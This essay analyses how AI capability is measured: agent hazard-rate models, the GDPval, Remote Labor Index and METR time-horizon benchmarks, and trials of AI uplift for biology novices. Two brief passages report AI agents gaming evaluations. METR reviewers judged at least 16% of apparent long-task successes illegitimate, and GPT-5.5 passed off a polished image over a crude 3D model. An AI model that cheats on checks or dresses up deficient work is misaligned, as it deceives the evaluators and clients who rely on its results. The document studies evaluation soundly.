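Ord fitted the formula to METR's results and found that it matched them about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. The formula implies that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Human success rates fell more slowly than the formula predicts. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. The formula would then predict about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks,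 but the measured rate was above 20%.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over the course of a task if k is below 1. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Two agents with the same half-life of an hour can then differ greatly at the extremes. With k = 1, an agent succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of up to 52 seconds and 6% of the time on four-hour tasks. With k = 0.6, the figures are about 3 seconds and 20%. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% length about 20 times higher, so the data gives almost no guidance on very reliable performance.

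Zhao showed that the failure rate may only appear to fall during a task, because the success curve averages over tasks with different failure rates. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes. Average success is 75% at 10 minutes and 52% at 40 minutes, whereas a single constant failure rate would have reduced it to 31%. The average falls slowly because success stays high on the tasks with the longer half-life, although the failure rate is constant within every task. Ord had noted this possibility in 2025. Zhao also proved that no success curve of the usual forms, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

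Zhao then gave two open models chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The long version of each problem began with the same steps as the short one. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps. The largest cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway value and asked for the second half as a new problem, errors fell back to the level seen on short problems.

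The experiments used small models and artificial problems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading agents. Still, success measured on short problems overstated success on the same steps inside longer ones, which matters for anyone who multiplies step scores. This result also complicates Zhao's own reanalysis of METR's repeated runs, which found no evidence of falling failure rates and some signs of rising ones in leading models. That analysis assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task, and the arithmetic experiments show that this can be false. Evaluators could test the assumption by recording whether a run is still correct at fixed checkpoints.

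### From steps to harm

To estimate harm from a workflow, an analyst also needs to know how many people try it and how much damage a success does:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success per attempt × severity

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled the first two factors for biological attacks. In their model, an actor must complete N independent steps between forming the intention and causing an event. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but there are far fewer of them.

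A simplified version with invented numbers has 10 powerful actors, who succeed at each step 90% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones, who succeed 30% of the time. Each actor tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 10 powerful actors | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 270 |

Removing four of the seven steps raises the number of successes by about half for powerful actors and more than a hundredfold for weak actors. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern. In their model, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor when the chain is long, but weak actors quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls. Montague (2023) summarizes them as arguing that weak actors are collectively the main danger, but in their model this is true only for short chains. Montague also notes their caveat that one step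 much harder than the rest could overturn the conclusion about who poses the greatest threat.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, applied the chain to ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. In their subjective judgment, ESM3 could make four of the seven steps easier, which they argue effectively shortens the chain. They contrast this with the view of Peppin and colleagues, who doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk. The product rule partly supports Qureshi and colleagues, because help at any step raises the total. But the chain gets shorter only when a step becomes nearly certain to succeed, and a step that goes from 30% to 33% is still far from certain. If one of the other three steps is almost impossible for weak actors, their overall chance stays tiny.

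The formula for expected harm also shows when a small uplift for many people outweighs a large one for a few. If AI multiplies a group's chance of success by a risk ratio RR and changes nothing else, the added harm is

attempts × baseline probability × severity × (RR − 1)

Suppose 20 specialists each have a 1% chance of success and AI triples it. That adds 20 × 0.01 × 2, or 0.4 expected successes. Now suppose 100,000 untrained people each have a 0.002% chance and AI raises it by 30%. That adds 100,000 × 0.00002 × 0.3, or 0.6. The smaller uplift does more harm because the larger group had ten times as many expected successes without AI.

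Severity can reverse this ranking. If a specialist's attack would hurt twice as many people as an attack by someone in the larger group, the specialists' 0.4 counts as 0.8, which exceeds the larger group's 0.6. AI could also persuade more people to try, which would raise the number of attempts even if nobody became more capable. A trial that reports only a risk ratio measures one of the formula's four factors.

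## Testing AI on finished pieces of work

Evaluators can avoid assumptions about retries and bottlenecks by giving an AI system a whole piece of work and judging the result. Three well-known tests do roughly this, and their results look hard to reconcile. In autumn 2025, the best model on OpenAI's GDPval matched or beat professionals on almost half of the deliverables, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) completed one project in forty.

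| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One specified deliverable | One whole freelance project | One test item, mostly in software |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours | Seconds to more than 20 hours |
| Judge | Professionals in the same occupation, blind | Trained evaluators and subject experts | Mostly automatic checks |
| Success | At least as good as a professional's version | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the professional's version | The output passes the check |
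| Headline number | Share of comparisons won or tied | Share of projects completed | Length of item completed half the time |
| Recent result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) |

### GDPval and its detailed instructions

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided at least 60% of their work tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 test items for 44 occupations. Each item has a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. Most items combine several O*NET work tasks, so the unit of analysis is larger than in exposure studies.

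The published scores come from a subset of 220 items, five per occupation. Graders from the same occupation see the request and the files, then rank unlabeled deliverables from models and from the professional. One comparison takes more than an hour on average, and two graders agree 71% of the time. Another professional of equal skill would lose many of these comparisons, so a model as good as the professionals would score closer to 50% than to 100%. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Models have since improved a great deal, so that figure is a poor guide to current ability.

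A paralegal preparing a filing usually needs to find out what the lawyer wants, which documents matter and what form the court expects. A GDPval request includes most of this information, so the AI doesn't have to find it. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people.

One experiment tested how much the instructions help by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, on average. The shorter versions left out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment covered only one model and an early version of the items, and GPT-5 could not ask questions, as a human worker could have.

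The score also depends on the cut-off for a pass. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%. When other professionals re-graded a sample of the losing deliverables, they rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the professional's version, and in 23% of cases the second grader preferred GPT-5's. About 18% of all deliverables were therefore unfit for use (29% of the 61% that lost), so GPT-5 would have scored about 82% if "good enough to use" had counted as a pass.

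### The Remote Labor Index and the client's verdict

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, an average of 28.9 hours each, and include 3D models, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The index excludes work that requires contact with other people, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that evaluators could not inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming).

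Evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's and give it one of three grades. The lowest grade means a reasonable client would reject it, the middle grade means it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and the highest means it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive one of the top two grades. Mazeika and colleagues first tried checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

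Evaluators reportedly agreed more than 94% of the time, but nearly every deliverable failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. If two people each passed 2.5% of projects at random, they would agree on about 95% of them.

At the release in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, an earlier score of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, and the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22.

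*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest scores, which come from Anthropic's own comparisons in November. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% (99 projects), Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% (51 projects) and GPT-6 Astra 20.8% (50 projects), so a single project separates the last two models.

Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better equipment. For the newer tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor where needed. It also added a second agent that criticized the work and sent it back for revision. The spending cap was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The evaluators did not report results for the newest models under the old set-up, so it is unknown how much of the rise comes from the models themselves.

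Replacing the human evaluators with AI would have changed the scores even more. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined pass rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which an evaluator could notice only by opening the 3D file.

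### How METR turns successes into a length of time

METR's headline measure is a length of time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the test items and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It uses estimates where it lacks reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each item six times. The items come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Security specialists have also built separate time horizons for cyberattacks.

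METR fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate p to the human working time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply success falls as items get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's figures for the best public models of early 2026, about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. The ratio of 8 between them gives a slope β of two thirds. On a curve this shallow, an agent would still complete a fifth of items that take a person 96 hours.

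Some of this eightfold gap comes from the formula. METR (2026) explains that even a few failures on very easy items flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full, the 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 7.8, the 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3, and the ratio between them would fall from 8 to 2.6.

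Repeated attempts at an item tend to have the same result, so a model with a 50% success rate doesn't have an even chance on every item. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among items that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always completed about a third and never completed another third. A manager who knew which items were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them, even though they take people far longer than its 80% horizon.

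METR warns that its January 2026 task set gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Of the set's 228 tasks, METR (2026) counted 31 that take people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

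On November 20, 2026, METR expanded its tests with tasks that would take people far longer, along with open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

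The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 items and 26 AI systems and found that items of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend in time horizons is more dependable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

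### Where the gap between the scores comes from

Few models have published results on more than one of these tests, but METR's curve allows a rough comparison. The last column below shows how often each model would be estimated to succeed on a software item of the same length as the other test's median item, assuming a β of two thirds for every model.

| Model | 50% horizon | Score on finished work | Success predicted by METR's curve |
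|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 39.0% on GDPval | 37% at 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 2.5% on RLI | 39% at 11.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 4.2% on RLI | 51% at 11.5 hours |

The close match for GPT-5 is partly luck, since passing an automatic check is a different achievement from beating a professional. On RLI, the prediction is more than ten times too high for both models. Even at the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, the curve predicts 37%.

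Project length does not explain the low scores. The Center for AI Safety reached the same conclusion by sorting RLI projects by human working time. Success was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas on GDPval it fell steadily, as multiplying the success probabilities of individual steps would suggest. RLI contains short jobs that agents in mid-2026 could not do, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, and long ones that they finished in minutes, such as some digital art.

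In autumn 2025, the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on RLI, a difference of about 45 percentage points.

If RLI projects got harder with length as quickly as METR's items do, raising the median length from 5 hours to 11.5 would lower 47.6% to about 34%. Length could therefore account for up to 13 points, though the flat pattern within RLI suggests it accounts for less.

The model's set-up probably accounts for a few more points. On GDPval, a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files carefully raised its win rate by 5 points and eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. An agent that works on animation or 3D models may gain more from the right software, but no one has published a comparison in which only the set-up changes.

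The judging standard probably explains very little. Both tests compare the output with a professional's version and count a tie as a success. If anything, RLI could be more lenient in close cases, because a deliverable can pass if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version does, even if it is less polished.

This leaves at least 27 points to be explained by the type of work, the file formats and the number of parts that have to be right. The ring project in RLI, for instance, required a 3D model and realistic images in both rose and yellow gold. If a project had five independent parts and an agent got each one right 47.6% of the time, it would complete only 2.4% of projects, almost exactly the score at RLI's release. The number of parts could therefore explain the whole gap in principle, but projects with more parts usually take longer, and longer projects were no harder.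 The type of work and the file formats are likelier explanations, since GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while RLI has many projects in design, video and audio.

### Whether deliverable tests overstate ability

Some critics argue that tests of specified deliverables make AI look too capable, because they omit the work of fitting a deliverable into an organization. GPT-5 did worse with shorter instructions, which is direct evidence for this. METR similarly considers its own items much "cleaner" than most paid work. It found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people scored the work as a whole, compared with automatic checks. METR also compares its human times to those of a new hire or an outside contractor. An employee who already knows the project would often be faster, so a two-hour item would often take that employee less than two hours.

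Newer models still have this problem. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the difference using data that OpenAI and Google published about research inside their companies. An extrapolation based on METR's method put the 80% horizon of the best models of September 2026 at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The size of these ratios is doubtful, because they fell to 33 and 41 when Naam compared estimates for the same models. The internal data may also include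 requests that no one could have completed, an objection that Naam discusses. Still, errors in the human completion times shift horizons by a factor of two or three, which is far too little to explain even the ratio of 33.

Leaving out integration matters less if people do that part anyway. A manager who delegates to a junior colleague also has to write instructions and check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what remains of the savings after checking. A GDPval deliverable takes a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's version takes 109. GPT-5 produced a version in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than the professional. If the professional reviews it once and redoes the work whenever it loses to the human version, the expected time is

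4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional then works only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. By the same formula, trying a model saves time only if it wins more than about 28% of the time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed professionals down.

This calculation assumes that someone has already written a good request and collected the right files. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, and the second group of graders labeled about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic. GDPval scores are therefore too optimistic for a company deciding whether to hand over a job completely, but less so for a professional who knows the context and will check the result.

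### Whether project tests understate usefulness

RLI has the opposite problem. It counts a floor plan with one wrong dimension as a failure, just like an empty folder, even though an architect could correct the plan in minutes. So an agent might save people a lot of time and still have an automation rate near zero.

The formula for GDPval can be extended to show how much this matters. Suppose that an agent completes a share a of projects, and that a freelancer can reuse a share s of the work in each failed one. Suppose also that checking a project takes 27% of the time needed to do it by hand, the same proportion as on GDPval. As a share of the time without AI, the freelancer's expected time is

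0.27 + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

| Automation rate (a) | Nothing reusable in failures (s = 0) | Half reusable (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 24% more time | 24% less time |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | 11% more time | 31% less time |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | 14% less time | 44% less time |

At an automation rate of 2.5%, the agent could save or waste a quarter of the freelancer's time, depending on how much of its failed work is reusable. It breaks even when that share is about 25%. Moving from the left column to the right changes the result more than all the improvement in RLI scores over thirteen months.

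RLI does not measure s, which probably varies with the kind of work. Most of GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval were usable, and a professional can often fix a report by rewriting a paragraph. A badly built 3D model may be quicker to remake than to repair. Some failures are also hard to see, and a freelancer who trusted GPT-5.5's bathroom picture would have lost more time than the table allows for. Wang and colleagues found large savings when a person took over the one step where an agent was stuck, but that was a single data-analysis item. Trials that time software developers with and without AI measure its effect on working time directly, though only for programming.

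Awarding partial credit for each part of a project would not solve the problem. If only the floor plan's dimensions were wrong, a checklist would give it nine points out of ten, but a builder could not use it. Mazeika and colleagues rank agents instead. Evaluators choose whichever of two agents' deliverables comes closer to completing the project, and the results feed into an Elo rating, the system used for chess players. A 400-point difference corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated agent. The ratings show whether unacceptable work is improving, but not whether anyone could save time by repairing it.

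They also report the dollar value of the projects an agent completes, which avoids treating a $20 job and a $10,000 job as equal. The median project cost $200 and the mean was $633. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most about a sixth of the projects' total value.

At these prices, the cost of running the agent matters too. Fable 5's spending cap was $150 per project. If checking costs 27% of a $200 project, or $54, a client whose agent spent the full $150 would pay $204 even for a perfect result. Most runs stayed below the cap, and the $10,000 projects leave far more room for savings.

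## Biology: exam questions, laboratory steps and whole workflows

Biosecurity evaluators set exam questions, watch people attempt single laboratory steps, or build a harmless stand-in for the whole workflow. They can't commission and inspect a finished product, as the Remote Labor Index does with floor plans, because the product would be a dangerous pathogen. Exam results suggested that the AI models of mid-2025 could give expert-level help, but laboratory results suggested that they helped much less.

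### Questions that virologists find hard

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR. The 94% is a share of experts, not of questions, and the experts averaged only 22%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except colleagues and language models.

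The scoring rule may explain part of this. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if the test-taker selects all the true statements and no others. Suppose a virologist judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the rest. The virologist would then get only 26% of six-statement questions right (0.8⁶), while a model that judges 90% of statements correctly would get 53% right. The scoring rule turns a 10-point advantage per statement into a 27-point advantage per question.

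Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends checking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. The virology test measured answers to well-posed questions, which supports the claim that o3 was a good adviser to someone who already knew what to ask. Finding out whether o3 helps novices requires a test with novices.

### Novices at a computer

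Zhang and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, ran such a test on computer-based problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and programming experience but little or no experience with biology experiments, typically did one longer problem each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. When they had AI, they could consult o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models, and compare the answers.

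The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it. The interval reported with that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure rather than success rates. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so the ratio of success rates (the risk ratio) was about 3.5. The gain varied considerably between tests.

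| Test | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31.0% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | Not reported |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | Not reported |

Long-Form Virology, a design problem with several parts, is the closest to a workflow of the study's eight task sets, and the only one on which AI did not help. This is weak evidence about whether the gain disappears as the unit gets larger, because the organizers gave every participant the paper that describes the method, which is probably the most useful thing an AI could have found for them. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

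The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to several models scored 25.3%. Testing only the model would have overstated how well these novices performed with it. The written results also come from only ten people who answered many questions, so they generalize better to other questions than to other people.

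### One trial, several answers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

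Participants received training only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in general chatbot use. They had to find their own protocols and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

After a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, there were four tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The first three tasks made up the core workflow, a model of how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence.

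| Unit | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Planned, primary |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | Planned, secondary |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | Planned, secondary |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | Planned, secondary |
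| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | Planned, secondary |
| A typical task, all data pooled | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | Added afterward |
| Single steps | Ahead at 21 of 22 | Ahead at 1 of 22 | – | Exploratory |

Writers describing the same experiment could report that AI made novices slightly less likely to finish, that it raised their success at working with cells by a quarter, or that it put them ahead on almost every task.

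### Four successes against five

The primary result depends on the nine people who finished, four with AI and five without. If one more person with AI and one fewer without it had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach statistical significance under the test Hong and colleagues used. That is a risk ratio of about 2.6, so even double the internet group's completion rate would not have been statistically significant.

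The trial was less sensitive than Hong and colleagues had planned. They chose the number of participants assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Their largest error was on the DNA task, which they expected 58.5% of the internet group to complete, but only 18.4% did. They calculate that, at the observed success rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

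The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 includes both a three-quarters cut in completion with AI and a more than doubling, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule out uplift. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, which many people had expected. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without, a ratio of 1.6 in favor of AI. The actual completion rates were about three times higher than these products with AI and five times higher without. The tasks were not independent, because participants had to succeed with cells before they could try to produce a virus, and people who were good at one task were probably good at others. Multiplying step-level results would therefore have greatly underestimated how many people finished and reversed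 the direction of the effect.

### Planned and unplanned analyses

Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome before the trial began and a detailed statistical plan later, while they still did not know who was in which group. They also planned the comparisons of single tasks but did not correct for making several of them, and each added comparison makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance.

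Cell growth came closest to significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Excluding people who left early weakens this comparison, because those who stayed in the AI group may have differed from those who stayed in the other group. The AI group also succeeded at cell growth about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit on this task more believable.

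The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing how few people finished. The model uses results from all five tasks, assumes that AI's effects on them are related, and allows for differences in participants' skill. Under those assumptions, AI probably helps with a typical task (85.5% probability), and an effect larger than 2.62 is unlikely. The upper limit for the primary outcome is also 2.62, but this is a coincidence.

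The lead at 21 of 22 steps looks like the strongest result in the table. If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, the chance of such a lopsided count would be about one in 180,000. But the steps are stages of only four tasks, and someone who reaches the fifth stage has passed the first four, so an early lead carries through to later steps. Hong and colleagues' own analysis of progress through each task, which takes this into account, puts the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. (Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17 steps.)

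The choice of cut-off can also change how groups compare on a single task. Hong and colleagues used two measures of partial progress toward producing a virus, both based on the share of cells that had taken up the new DNA. At a cut-off of 25% of cells, the groups were almost level (13.2% for the internet group and 13.0% for the AI group). At 5%, the AI group was ahead. They also lowered the cut-off for producing a virus to a fifth of its original level after the sessions had ended, but before they knew which group each result came from.

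Even the largest unit in the trial is smaller than a real workflow. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not carry the output of one task into the next. The organizers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so a participant whose own DNA assembly was flawed could still produce a virus. That would be impossible if each task used the previous task's output. Because the three tasks were separate, the trial's completion rates probably overstate how many people could have completed the whole workflow under the same conditions.

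### Comparing the laboratory with the computer

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the 4.16 from the computer-based study with the trial's results and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is probably right, but comparing these numbers exaggerates the difference. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, whereas the trial's 1.25 for growing cells is a risk ratio, equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.8. The risk ratio for growing cells also could not have exceeded 1.8, even with perfect help, because 55.3% of people succeeded without AI. A group that starts at 5%, by contrast, could in principle improve twentyfold.

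Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between exams and the laboratory. Experts write exam questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models poorly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

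### Bad hands or bad advice

Many people read the trial as evidence that *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from practice, protects against misuse. The step-level data seemed to support this reading. In the AI group, 56 people requested the correct materials for the DNA task but only 12 completed it, so a lack of hands-on skill appeared to be the bottleneck.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones at the bench. The researchers re-scored the step by which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

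| People in the AI group | Original scoring | Re-scored |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success at the bench, given a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Changing the definition of one step doubles the estimated success rate at the next. It also shifts much of the explanation for failure from participants' laboratory skill to the choice of DNA and method. That choice is a purely computational problem, and the models often gave wrong advice on it. Better models could remove that obstacle without anyone becoming more skilled at laboratory work. The new counts cover only people who had AI, so they do not change the comparison between the groups.

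Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defense against misuse, since the simplest route needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive and growing, a task often thought to depend on a mentor. But fewer than one in five completed either of the other core tasks, so basic skills were still hard for most novices to learn in eight weeks.

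### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory had run a similar but much smaller comparison in 2025. About ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a protein, a standard laboratory exercise. Some used an AI reasoning model and others used only the internet. The researchers recorded which segments of the work each person completed. The results favored the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

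The pilot's result is in the same direction as most of Active Site's single-task results, but it adds almost no statistical weight. With ten people split evenly between two groups, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant. The pilot was more useful as a rehearsal, because the organizers saw how novices deal with equipment and with an AI that is sometimes wrong. Participants in both studies lost time to incorrect answers from the models.

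### Whether novices are the right people to test

Critics object that the Active Site trial tested novices rather than people trained in biology, who start much closer to a working weapon, can ask better questions and are more likely to catch a model's mistakes. They argue that if AI creates a new danger, it will probably do so first by helping trained people, so a trial of novices will detect it late.

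The objection is strong for new kinds of pathogen, which novices are unlikely to design with any plausible amount of help. It is weaker for known pathogens, where methods are already published and the number of people helped matters. Under the formula for expected harm, a small uplift for a very large group can outweigh a big one for a few specialists. Yet the completion rate was near 6% even on a simplified workflow with a laboratory provided, so most novices are still far from being able to use that uplift.

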